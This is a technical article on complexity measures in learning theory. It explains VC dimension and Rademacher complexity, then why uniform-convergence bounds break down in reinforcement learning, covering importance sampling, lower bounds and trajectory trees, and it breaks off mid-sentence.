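# Complexity measures for hypothesis classes in reinforcement learning, and why Rademacher bounds do not carry over

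## Hypothesis classes, uniform convergence and the reinforcement-learning problem

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs. Its best-developed part concerns supervised learning, where each example comes with the correct answer, such as an email marked as spam or not spam. The learner chooses from a set of candidates called a hypothesis class, and a complexity measure quantifies how rich that class is. For yes/no classification, the VC dimension determines how many examples the learner needs, up to modest factors. The Rademacher complexity often gives a sharper estimate because it takes the actual data into account.

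In reinforcement learning, a learner acts in an environment step by step and looks for a way of acting that earns a high reward. Reinforcement learning also uses hypothesis classes, but the complexity measures from supervised learning do not by themselves determine how much experience the learner needs. Theorists have spent more than a decade developing replacements, which are easier to understand after learning the supervised theory and the conditions it depends on.

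### Learning from one fixed sample

Suppose that an unknown distribution $D$ produces examples $z$. In classification an example is a pair: an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. Write $\ell_f(z)$ for the loss of hypothesis $f$ on example $z$. With the 0/1 loss this is 1 if $f$ predicts the wrong label and 0 if it predicts the right one. The population risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh example, and the empirical risk is its average loss on a sample $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$:

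$$L(f)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}[\ell_f(z)],\qquad \hat L_S(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_f(z_i).$$

The learner wants a hypothesis with small risk $L$ but can compute only the empirical risk $\hat L_S$. The obvious rule, empirical risk minimization (ERM), is to pick the hypothesis with the smallest $\hat L_S$. However, a hypothesis can have low empirical risk by luck. If $2^{20}$ hypotheses, about a million, each guess labels by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one labels all 20 examples in a sample correctly is about 63 percent, and that hypothesis is no better than the rest on new examples.

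Uniform convergence rules this out. It holds at accuracy $\varepsilon$ when, with high probability, a single sample gives $|\hat L_S(f)-L(f)|\le\varepsilon$ for every $f$ in the class at once. The hypothesis ERM chooses then has a population risk at most $\varepsilon$ above its empirical risk. That empirical risk is no larger than the empirical risk of the best hypothesis in the class, which is at most $\varepsilon$ above its own population risk. So the population risk of ERM's choice is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best in the class.

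For a finite class $\mathcal F$ the required sample size takes two lines. If losses lie in $[0,1]$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that one particular hypothesis has an empirical risk more than $\varepsilon$ off by $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Adding up these probabilities over the class gives at most $2|\mathcal F|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and this falls below $\delta$ as soon as

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

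Logarithms are natural throughout. For the class of a million coin-tossers, $|\mathcal F|=2^{20}$, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is $\log(2^{21}\cdot 20)\approx 17.55$ and the denominator is $0.02$, which gives 878 labelled examples. With 95 percent confidence, a sample of that size estimates all million risks to within 0.1, and ERM returns a hypothesis whose risk is within 0.2 of the best in the class. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Statistical Limits of Generalization*, give the same guarantee under its common name, the "Occam's razor" bound. Doubling the class requires only 35 more examples. A learner that collected a separate sample of 878 for each hypothesis would need about 920 million.

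Many useful classes are infinite, and for those the count $|\mathcal F|$ is useless. For example, a threshold on a line labels every number below some cut-off $a$ "yes" and the rest "no". There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can label 1,000 distinct points in only 1,001 ways. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension builds on this observation. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, since no cut-off labels the smaller number "no" and the larger "yes", so their VC dimension is 1. For intervals it is 2, and for axis-aligned rectangles in the plane it is 4. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the VC dimension, since a class of rounded sine waves with one adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension.

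If the VC dimension $d$ is finite, the number of labellings that the class produces on $n$ points grows polynomially, to at most $(en/d)^d$ once $n$ exceeds $d$, instead of doubling with every new point. This gives uniform convergence with a sample of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. If $d$ is infinite, then for any sample size there is a larger shattered set, on which the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the rest, so no algorithm succeeds on every distribution. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, calls the supervised story "more or less complete" because a class of classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM is then optimal up to logarithmic factors.

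### Random signs as a test for overfitting

The VC dimension applies to yes/no functions, and it is the same number whatever distribution the data come from. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, wanted a penalty that depends on the sample, partly because earlier work had found that a fixed penalty cannot be effective in every case. Toss a fair coin for each example and record the results as signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class on the sample $S$, and the population version, are

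$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_f(z_i)\Big],\qquad \mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{S\sim D^n}\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)\big].$$

The supremum is inside the average over signs, so the hypothesis that maximizes the sum may differ from one pattern of signs to another. Bartlett and Mendelson used $2/n$ instead of $1/n$ and took the absolute value of the sum, but the form above is now more common. The same formula works for any real-valued functions, with their values in place of the losses.

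Random signs help measure overfitting because they are pure noise. If, for almost every pattern of signs, the class contains a hypothesis that matches it, then the class would also have contained a good match for the real data, whatever they had been, and a low training error is no evidence of a real regularity. If no hypothesis in the class can match noise, one with a low training error probably reflects a real regularity. The signs also split the sample at random into two parts, and the sum in the formula compares a hypothesis's loss on one part with its loss on the other. A large complexity means that some hypothesis can have a low loss on one part and a high loss on the other, as can happen when a learner trains on one part and is tested on the other.

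A class with a single function has Rademacher complexity 0, because the function's correlation with random signs averages to zero. A class of two functions, one equal to $+1$ everywhere and the other equal to $-1$ everywhere, has complexity of about 0.08 on 100 points. The class of all functions with values $\pm1$ has complexity 1, because it contains a function that matches any given pattern of signs.

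The link from this quantity to the risk is an argument by the name of symmetrization. Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, goes through it slowly. The aim is to bound the worst gap between population and empirical risk, on average over samples. The population risk is awkward because nobody can compute it, so the proof replaces it with the empirical risk on a second, imaginary sample $S'=(z'_1,\dots,z'_n)$ that comes independently from the same distribution (often called the "ghost sample"). This can only increase the worst gap, since a hypothesis that may depend on both samples can exploit the accidents of both. Now $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are interchangeable: swapping them gives a pair of samples that was exactly as likely. Swapping flips the sign of the $i$-th term in the difference, so the proof may decide each swap by a coin toss without changing the average. What remains is a sum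 with random signs, which splits into two parts, one for each sample:

$$\mathbb E_S\sup_f\big(L(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big)\le \mathbb E_{S,S',\sigma}\sup_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(\ell_f(z'_i)-\ell_f(z_i)\big)\le 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F).$$

This controls the average gap. To get a statement about the one sample that the learner actually holds, note that replacing a single example changes the worst gap by at most $1/n$ when losses lie in $[0,1]$. McDiarmid's inequality turns that into concentration around the average, and the result is the standard generalization bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

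$$L(f)\ \le\ \hat L_S(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a two-sided version of this chain in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The formalization states some technical conditions on uncountable classes that textbooks usually leave implicit, but it does not change the argument.

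To use the bound one needs an estimate of the complexity. For a finite class, Massart's lemma supplies it: if losses lie in $[0,1]$, then

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal F|}{n}}.$$

As *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) stresses, the lemma holds for each fixed sample, whereas symmetrization requires an average over samples. For the class of $2^{20}$ hypotheses and 878 examples, the lemma bounds the complexity by 0.18, and the generalization bound then guarantees a gap of at most 0.40, four times the 0.1 from the direct calculation. The general method is more useful for infinite classes. Only the behaviour on the sample matters, so the number of distinct labellings can replace $|\mathcal F|$. Thresholds produce 1,001 labellings of 1,000 points, so their complexity is at most 0.12. For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most $B$ and inputs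 of length at most $C$, Sutherland derives the bound $BC/\sqrt n$, which does not depend on the input dimension.

Bartlett and Mendelson showed that the learner can estimate the Rademacher complexity from one sample and one draw of the random signs, but this requires solving an optimization problem over the whole class, which is often hard.

All of this rests on three conditions. First, the data come from one fixed distribution, and the hypotheses are tested on that same distribution; otherwise $L(f)$ is not the quantity of interest. Second, the draws are independent. Swapping $z_i$ and $z'_i$ requires independence, as do the inequalities of Hoeffding and McDiarmid. Third, the learner can compute the loss of every hypothesis on every example. Textbooks seldom list this condition because it is so natural in supervised learning. Given a labelled email, the learner can compute the loss of any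 spam filter on it, including filters that nobody has ever run, so the same 878 examples can be used to evaluate a million hypotheses.

### The reinforcement-learning problem

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In the episodic version, each episode lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon. The environment draws a first state $s_1$ from a starting distribution. At step $h$ the learner, in state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and receives a reward $r_h$, and the environment draws the next state $s_{h+1}$ from a distribution $P(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$. "Markov" means that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. The record of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. Theorists usually scale rewards so that the total over an episode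 lies between 0 and 1, and include the step number in the state.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state. Its value function $V^\pi$ gives the reward it can expect from a state onwards, and its Q-function gives the same for a state together with a first action, after which the policy takes over:

$$V^\pi_h(s)=\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^H r_t\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi_h(s,a)=\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^H r_t\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a\Big].$$

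$V^\pi$, written without a step or a state, is the value of $\pi$ averaged over starting states, and it gives a single number for judging the policy. The occupancy measure $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that a learner following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Multiplying it by the average reward for each state and action, and summing over all states, actions and steps, gives $V^\pi$.

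A two-step game illustrates the definitions. From the start, "left" always leads to room A, while "right" leads to room B with probability 0.8 and to room A otherwise. Opening the box in room B gives a reward of 1, and all other actions give 0. The policy "right, then open" has an occupancy of 0.8 on room B at step 2 and a value of 0.8, while "left, then open" has an occupancy of 1 on room A at step 2 and a value of 0. The two policies generate different data from the same environment.

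Every MDP has an optimal policy $\pi^\star$, and its Q-function $Q^\star$ satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^\star_h(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r_h+\max_{a'}Q^\star_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')\,\big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a\big],$$

with $Q^\star_{H+1}=0$. Anyone who knows the environment can solve it backwards from the last step. Taking the action with the largest $Q^\star$ in each state, the greedy choice, is then optimal.

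### Models, value functions and policies as hypothesis classes

If there are few states, the learner can try every action in every state often enough to estimate what happens. The number of trials needed grows with the number of states, and 100 yes/no features already give about $10^{30}$ states. The learner therefore needs a hypothesis class to generalize from the states it has seen to those it has not. The blog essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* sorts hypothesis classes by what their members describe. A model class $\mathcal M$ contains candidate environments, each with its own transitions and rewards. A value-function class $\mathcal Q$ contains candidates for $Q^\star$. A policy class $\Pi$ contains ways of acting, such as all the policies that a neural network of a given shape can represent.

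The learner can turn a model class into a value-function class by solving the Bellman equation for each candidate environment to get its $Q^\star$. It can then turn the value-function class into a policy class by taking each candidate's greedy policy. Neither step can increase the number of candidates, so $|\Pi|\le|\mathcal Q|\le|\mathcal M|$, and both can greatly reduce it. In the two-room game, changing the 0.8 to 0.7 changes the model and $Q^\star$, but the greedy policy is still "right, then open". Adding a room C with an equally good box, and having "right" lead there instead of to B, changes the transitions but not $Q^\star$. A learner therefore starts with the most knowledge about the environment when it has a model class, and the least when it has only a policy class.

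How much may one assume about the class? Realizability is the assumption that it contains the truth, which means the real environment for a model class, $Q^\star$ for a value-function class and $\pi^\star$ for a policy class. Agnostic learning does without it. The agnostic goal in reinforcement learning is to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$V^{\hat\pi}\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}V^\pi-\varepsilon,$$

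whether or not any member of $\Pi$ is any good. The sample complexity is the number of interactions that the learner needs for this. In classification the choice between the two settings matters only moderately: the sample size grows like $1/\varepsilon$ with realizability and like $1/\varepsilon^2$ without, logarithms aside. In reinforcement learning a great deal more hangs on it, and researchers disagree about which setting deserves the attention. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* finds realizability reasonable, since the very large networks in current use probably come close to containing the truth. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, call it a fragile assumption that rarely holds in practice. They add that the best policy may be simple when the optimal value function is very complicated, so that a learner could have a good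 policy class and no hope of a good value-function class.

### Forms of access

In supervised learning a sample is a sample. In reinforcement learning the answer to "how many?" depends on how the learner may collect data, and five arrangements cover most of the literature:

- With a **generative model**, the learner names any state and action and receives a random next state and reward.
- With **local resets**, the learner can go back to any state it has already visited and continue from there.
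- With **exploratory resets**, the learner can start episodes from a given distribution over the states at each step, as well as from the usual start.
- With **online access**, the learner can only run whole episodes from the start with a policy of its choice.
- With **offline data**, the learner receives a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot interact at all.

A generative model can simulate local resets, and local resets can simulate online access, so anything impossible with a generative model is also impossible in the two weaker settings. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a generative model removes the need to explore, while an online learner has to balance exploring against earning reward and an offline learner has to cope with data that may not cover what a new policy would do. A sample is one transition with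 a generative model or offline data, and one episode in the other settings. This changes sample counts by a factor of about $H$, which theorists mostly ignore.

### Classification as a one-step problem

Supervised classification is a special case of this reinforcement-learning problem, as Kakade and Sun point out. The horizon is 1, there are two actions, the state is the input $x$, the action is the predicted label, and the reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. A policy is then a classifier with value $V^\pi=1-L(\pi)$, and the agnostic goal above becomes finding a classifier whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The VC dimension governs the sample complexity as before.

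When binary classification is treated as a one-step reinforcement-learning problem, a learner that sees the correct label knows the reward of both actions. If it saw only the reward for its own prediction, it could still infer the other, because exactly one of the two labels is correct. With ten labels and the same feedback, a reward of 0 rules out one label and leaves nine, so the learner can no longer score every policy on every example. One-step problems in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it took are called contextual bandits.

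Horizon 1 is also simpler because the action cannot influence the state, so every policy faces the same distribution of inputs. From horizon 2 onwards, the policy helps determine which states occur, and the conditions behind the supervised bounds no longer hold as they stand.

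## Where the definition of Rademacher complexity fails in reinforcement learning

The obvious way to extend the supervised theory is to replace hypotheses with policies and losses with total rewards. Let $G(\tau)=r_1+\dots+r_H\in[0,1]$ be the total reward in a trajectory $\tau$, and let $P^\pi$ be the distribution of trajectories under policy $\pi$. The value of a policy is then an average, $V^\pi=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P^\pi}[G(\tau)]$, just as the population risk was an average of losses. The next step would be to write down the Rademacher average for a policy class $\Pi$.

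### Attempts at a definition

Suppose that the learner has recorded $n$ trajectories with some fixed policy. Copying the supervised formula gives

$$\mathbb E_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,G(\tau_i)\Big].$$

In this formula, $\pi$ appears under the supremum but not inside the sum. The total reward of a recorded trajectory does not depend on $\pi$, so the sum is the same for every policy, and its average over the random signs is 0 for every policy class. In the supervised formula, the hypothesis appears inside the sum because the loss compares its prediction with the label.

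To bring $\pi$ into the sum, give each policy its own trajectories $\tau_i^\pi$, drawn from $P^\pi$, and consider

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,G(\tau_i^\pi).$$

The average of the supremum has no definite value when each policy is evaluated on its own trajectories. It depends on the joint distribution of all policies' trajectories, but an MDP fixes only the distribution of each policy's trajectories separately. For example, suppose there are $2^{20}$ policies, each of which earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $n=20$. The same class and environment allow very different averages. If one coin toss per episode settles the reward of all policies together, the class behaves like a single function and the average is 0. If each policy has its own tosses, some policy comes very close to matching any pattern of signs, and the average is nearly 0.5.

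A third version is well defined for any distribution $D$ over states. With two actions coded as 0 and 1, the sum can use the actions themselves, $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\pi(s_i)$, which is how Li writes the average for classifiers. This average measures how well the policies' actions can correlate with random signs on states from $D$. It bounds the error in estimating how often each policy would take action 1 on those states, but not the error in estimating $V^\pi$. So "ill-defined" strictly applies only to the formula with a separate sample for each policy. Once the data distribution is fixed, a Rademacher average exists, but it may not bound the error in estimating the quantity the learner cares about.

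In *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Joseph, Velez and Roy (2018) defined a Rademacher average for policies. They treated the random noise in the environment as the input, as an email is the input to a spam filter. A policy and a sequence of noise together determine the total reward, so the average is well defined. The noise usually can't be observed, however, so they replaced real episodes with artificial ones, stitched together from recorded transitions that start near the right state and action. This requires dynamics, rewards and policies that change smoothly, and it adds an error that grows with the distance between the recorded transitions and the ones the policy would have produced. The argument also has a gap, because the final inequality bounds the Rademacher average from below, while a guarantee on the return needs a bound from above. In three small simulations,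 including balancing a pendulum, their method still did better with little data than one that always used the largest policy class, which is evidence for choosing small classes when data are scarce, but not for the bound.

### Why one sample no longer serves every hypothesis

The supervised bounds assume one fixed distribution, independent draws, and a loss that the learner can compute for every hypothesis on every example. Reinforcement learning violates all three assumptions, and value functions add another difficulty.

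When the hypotheses are policies, each one determines its own distribution over episodes. In the two-room game, every episode of "left, then open" passes through room A. A learner with a billion such episodes can estimate the value of that policy almost exactly but has no information about "right, then open", whose reward comes from a box in a room that no recorded episode reached. If the data come from a policy $\beta$, the error in evaluating $\pi$ includes the gap between an average over $n$ episodes and the expectation under $P^\beta$, which shrinks as $n$ grows, and the gap between the expectations under $P^\beta$ and $P^\pi$, which does not depend on $n$. Symmetrization fails at its first step, where a ghost sample stands in for the population value. The ghost sample would have to come from $P^\pi$, while the recorded sample comes from $P^\beta$, so the proof cannot swap episodes between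 them.

Even where all policies face the same states, as in a contextual bandit, the learner sees rewards only for the actions it took. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) includes this restriction in its model of longer episodes. If the learner picks among ten actions at random, a recorded reward can be used to evaluate a given policy only when that policy would have picked the same action, which happens one time in ten. At horizon 1, this multiplies the required sample size by about the number of actions $A$. Over $H$ steps, a random episode matches a given policy's actions at every step with probability only $1/A^H$.

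A learner that uses value functions tests a candidate $f$ for $Q^\star$ by comparing $f(s_h,a_h)$ with the target $r_h+\max_{a'}f(s_{h+1},a')$. This target depends on $f$, whereas a label in supervised learning does not depend on the hypothesis being tested. On a fixed data set, the squared differences form an ordinary function class with a Rademacher complexity, but a small average squared difference no longer implies that $f$ is close to $Q^\star$.

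Finally, most learners use the episodes so far to choose the next policy, so the draws are not independent. Replacing an early episode with its independent copy from the ghost sample could change all the later ones. Even a plain average can be biased. Suppose a box pays 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and the learner opens it a second time only if the first opening paid. The average payout is 0 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25, and 1 with probability 0.25. Its expected value is therefore 0.375, although the expected payout of each opening is 0.5. A learner can avoid this problem by drawing a new batch of episodes for each test, as the algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues does, so that the draws within a batch are independent.

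### What the repairs cost

The most direct fix is to run every policy in the class separately, so that each has its own sample from its own distribution and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. For $2^{20}$ policies, this takes 920 million episodes, as many as there were samples in the supervised example. The number of episodes grows in proportion to $|\Pi|$ instead of $\log|\Pi|$, and as Joseph and colleagues note, an infinite class would need infinite data.

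Another fix is to evaluate all policies under the same external randomness, which generally requires a simulator. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) uses a simulator to reuse data across a class of strategies, with a complexity measure that generalizes the VC dimension.

The third repair, reweighting, works with ordinary online access. The learner collects one sample with a policy that tries every action, then reweights it to correct for the difference between that policy and the one being evaluated.

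### Reweighting one sample

Let the learner choose each of its $H$ actions uniformly at random, and let $P^{\mathrm{unif}}$ be the resulting distribution of trajectories. Write $\rho$ for the starting distribution and $p(r,s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that the environment responds to action $a$ in state $s$ with reward $r$ and next state $s'$. For a deterministic policy $\pi$, the probability of a trajectory is

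$$P^\pi(\tau)=\rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^H \mathbf 1[\pi(s_h)=a_h]\;p(r_h,s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the last factor has no next state. For random actions the formula is the same with $1/A$ in place of each indicator. Dividing one by the other cancels everything that depends on the environment:

$$\frac{P^\pi(\tau)}{P^{\mathrm{unif}}(\tau)}=A^H\,\mathbf 1[\pi\sim\tau],$$

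where $\pi\sim\tau$ means that $\pi$ would have taken every action in the trajectory. The learner does not know $\rho$ or $p$, but it can compute this ratio. It can therefore estimate the value of any policy from $n$ random episodes:

$$\hat v^\pi=\frac{A^H}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[\pi\sim\tau_i]\,G(\tau_i).$$

This is the importance-sampling estimator. Each episode counts either for nothing or for $A^H$ times its reward. The textbook by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the short proof that it is unbiased. The expectation of one term is

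$$\sum_\tau P^{\mathrm{unif}}(\tau)\,\frac{P^\pi(\tau)}{P^{\mathrm{unif}}(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)=V^\pi.$$

The division is legitimate because random actions produce every trajectory that $\pi$ can produce.

The price appears in the spread. A single term lies anywhere between 0 and $A^H$. Its second moment follows from the same change of distribution, applied to $G^2$:

$$\mathbb E^{\mathrm{unif}}\big[A^{2H}\,\mathbf 1[\pi\sim\tau]\,G(\tau)^2\big]=A^H\,\mathbb E^\pi[G(\tau)^2]\ \le\ A^H.$$

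So the variance is at most $A^H$, and it equals $A^H-1$ for a policy that earns a total reward of 1 in every episode.

For the sample size, use Bernstein's inequality, which takes both the variance and the range into account. If $n$ independent draws have variance at most $v$ and range at most $b$, their average misses the expectation by more than $t$ with probability at most $2\exp\!\big(-nt^2/(2v+2bt/3)\big)$. Here $v$ and $b$ are both $A^H$. Adding up the failure probabilities over the class shows that all the estimates are within $t$ of the true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

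$$n\ \ge\ A^H\Big(2+\frac{2t}{3}\Big)\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{t^2}.$$

If we set $t=\varepsilon/2$ and choose the policy with the highest estimate, that policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. For $\varepsilon\le1$, $10\,A^H\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, which matches the order $A^H\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ that Jia and colleagues state.

The textbook by Agarwal and colleagues states a factor of $A^H$, but it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, and solving the resulting bound for $n$ gives $A^{2H}$. The factor of $A^H$ is correct, but deriving it requires Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance. With two actions and 20 steps, $A^H$ is about a million and $A^{2H}$ is about a trillion.

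With reweighting, all three supervised conditions hold again. The trajectories come from one fixed distribution, they are independent, and the learner can compute a score for every policy on every episode. The number of episodes needed therefore depends only logarithmically on the size of the class. For example, take ten steps with two actions each and a class of $2^{1000}$ policies, which is too many to run one by one. For an accuracy of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 147 million random episodes. The class can also be infinite. With two actions, a policy is a yes/no function of the state, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that the VC dimension of the class can then replace $\log|\Pi|$. The supervised measure thus still reflects how many policies the learner has to compare at once. The factor $A^H$ depends only on the number of actions and steps, and no supervised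 measure of the class includes it.

### A tree with one rewarded leaf

The standard counterexample to the idea that a better algorithm could avoid the factor is a binary tree of depth 20. The learner goes left or right 20 times and reaches one of $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ leaves, only one of which gives a reward of 1. The policy class contains the open-loop policies, which fix all 20 actions in advance and ignore the state, so there is one policy for each leaf. The natural logarithm of the class size is 13.9. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls this the canonical example of a small class that is hard to learn.

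A classification problem with as many hypotheses as the tree has policies needs 878 labelled examples to come within 0.2 of the best hypothesis. If one hypothesis is perfect, as one policy is in the tree, about 85 examples are enough. Every example tests every hypothesis, and a hypothesis with an error of 0.2 is wrong on about a fifth of the examples, so bad hypotheses are eliminated quickly. In the tree, each episode tests only one policy. An episode without a reward eliminates one candidate out of a million and gives no information about which of the others is rewarded. A learner that never repeats a path needs about 524,000 episodes on average, and 996,000 to succeed with 95 percent probability. Accepting a policy worse than the best hardly reduces these numbers, because every other policy in the class is worth 0.

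The tree also helps to tell the failures apart. If the learner saw the reward for both actions in every state it visited, each episode would test two neighbouring leaves, and the search would take half as long. The remaining half million episodes are needed because the states the learner visits depend on its policy. A generative model does not help much either. It lets the learner go directly to the last step, but Agarwal and colleagues show that the learner still has to try on the order of $A^H$ leaves.

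This example has two relevant Rademacher averages, and only the second bounds the error in the values. The first measures how well the open-loop policies can match random signs with their actions on 878 states from any fixed distribution. Massart's lemma bounds it by 0.18, as it would for any class of $2^{20}$ classifiers, but the learner still needs about a million episodes. The second uses the reweighted scores $A^H\,\mathbf 1[\pi\sim\tau]\,G(\tau)$ on uniformly random episodes, for which symmetrization is valid. Only a visit to the rewarded leaf gives a nonzero score. With 878 episodes, the probability of such a visit is less than one in a thousand, but the score is then about a million, and the Rademacher average works out at 0.5. Symmetrization doubles it, so the bound on the average gap is 1, which is useless for values between 0 and 1. The second average stays large until the learner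 has seen most of the leaves. It is still 0.48 after 100,000 episodes, and it falls to 0.13 after ten million.

Reweighting is also a poor choice for the open-loop class. For an accuracy of 0.1, the formula above gives 3.8 billion episodes, four times as many as running each policy separately. Reweighting is worthwhile when the class is much larger than $A^H$, but this class has exactly $A^H$ policies.

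### The no-free-lunch bound

The tree has noise-free rewards and an enormous number of states. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved a sharper result with noisy rewards and only $2H$ states. Each step has a good state and a bad state, which look the same to the learner. One sequence of actions, unknown to the learner, keeps it in the good states, and a single wrong action sends it to the bad ones for the rest of the episode. At the end, the learner receives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ if every action was correct and $\tfrac12$ otherwise. Its observations before the final reward carry no information, so the problem is the same as choosing among $N=A^H$ slot machines, one of which is slightly better than the others.

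The proof compares two worlds, one in which path $i$ is better and one in which all the paths are fair coins. The learner can tell them apart only through the episodes in which it follows path $i$, and with $T$ episodes the average path gets $T/N$ of them. If the better path is chosen at random, this limits the probability that the learner names it to

$$\frac1N+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{8\varepsilon^2T}{N}}.$$

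With $T=N/(72\varepsilon^2)$, the second term is $1/6$. For 20 binary steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $T$ is 1.46 million episodes. After that many episodes, the best possible learner identifies the right path only 17 percent of the time. The number of episodes must therefore grow like $A^H/\varepsilon^2$, while $\log|\Pi|$ is only $H\log A$.

Knowing that the class contains the true value function does not help in this construction. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also built a class with one value function per path. Each function predicts $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ as long as the actions so far follow its path and $\tfrac12$ after the first departure. The class contains the true $Q^\star$ and the logarithm of its size is again $H\log A$, but the same lower bound applies. They avoided this lower bound by also restricting the environment. If the optimal values depend only on the current observation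 and the action, transitions are deterministic, and each step has at most $M$ hidden states, then the number of episodes their algorithm needs is on the order of $MA^2H^6/\varepsilon^3$ times the logarithm of the class size. This bound has no exponential factor, but it depends on $M$, a property of the environment.

Jia and colleagues restate the lower bound as a no-free-lunch theorem. For an MDP with $S$ states, there is a policy class for which any learner, even one with a generative model, needs at least on the order of

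$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ SA\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. In the tree, $A^H$ and $|\Pi|$ are both about one million and $SA$ is about two million, so no term offers a way out. The bound is nearly tight, since with online access a learner can achieve $\min\{A^H,|\Pi|,HSA\}/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. Reweighting gives the first term and a fresh sample per policy gives the second. The third comes from standard algorithms for small state spaces, which estimate the environment state by state and ignore the policy class altogether.

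The theorem concerns the worst class, and for some classes the minimum is far larger than the number of episodes needed. Jia and colleagues describe a class in which each policy takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. With enough states the minimum is $2^H$, but on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors. No policy in the class takes action 1 more than once in an episode, so the learner can collect its data with $H$ policies, each taking action 1 at one step and action 0 at all the others, instead of choosing every action at random.

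## Recovering uniform convergence with simulators and fixed random numbers

Reweighting lets a learner evaluate every policy on one sample, but it takes on the order of $A^H$ episodes. A learner with a simulator can instead fix the environment's random numbers in advance and compute how each policy would have performed under them. Because every policy then faces the same random draws, just as every spam filter faces the same emails, much of the supervised theory applies again.

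### Trajectory trees

Kearns and colleagues assume a generative model and, to simplify notation, two actions. Their unit of data is the trajectory tree. The learner puts the start state at the root and calls the generative model once for each action. The two next states become the root's children, and each reward goes on the link to its child. The learner repeats this at every new node until the tree reaches depth $H$.

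A deterministic policy follows one path through the tree, choosing an action at each node and moving to the corresponding child. Its score $R(\pi,T)$ on a tree $T$ is the sum of the rewards along that path. In the two-room game, building a tree takes six simulator calls, two at the root and two at each child. In about 80 percent of trees the "right" link leads to room B, and "right, then open" scores 1. We can score every other policy on the same tree without further calls, including "left, then open", which scores 0.

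For any one policy, the score has exactly the distribution of the total reward in an ordinary episode. To see this, imagine building the policy's path first and the rest of the tree afterwards. The order of the calls does not affect the distribution of the tree, and the path on its own is just an episode. So the average over $m$ independent trees,

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R(\pi,T_i),$$

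is an unbiased estimate of $V^\pi$. The policy need not see the whole state. Kearns and colleagues give the example of an elevator controller: the simulator can keep track of how many riders are waiting on each floor, while the policy sees only which call buttons are lit.

A tree also fixes how one policy's luck is related to another's, which separate trajectories left open, and so

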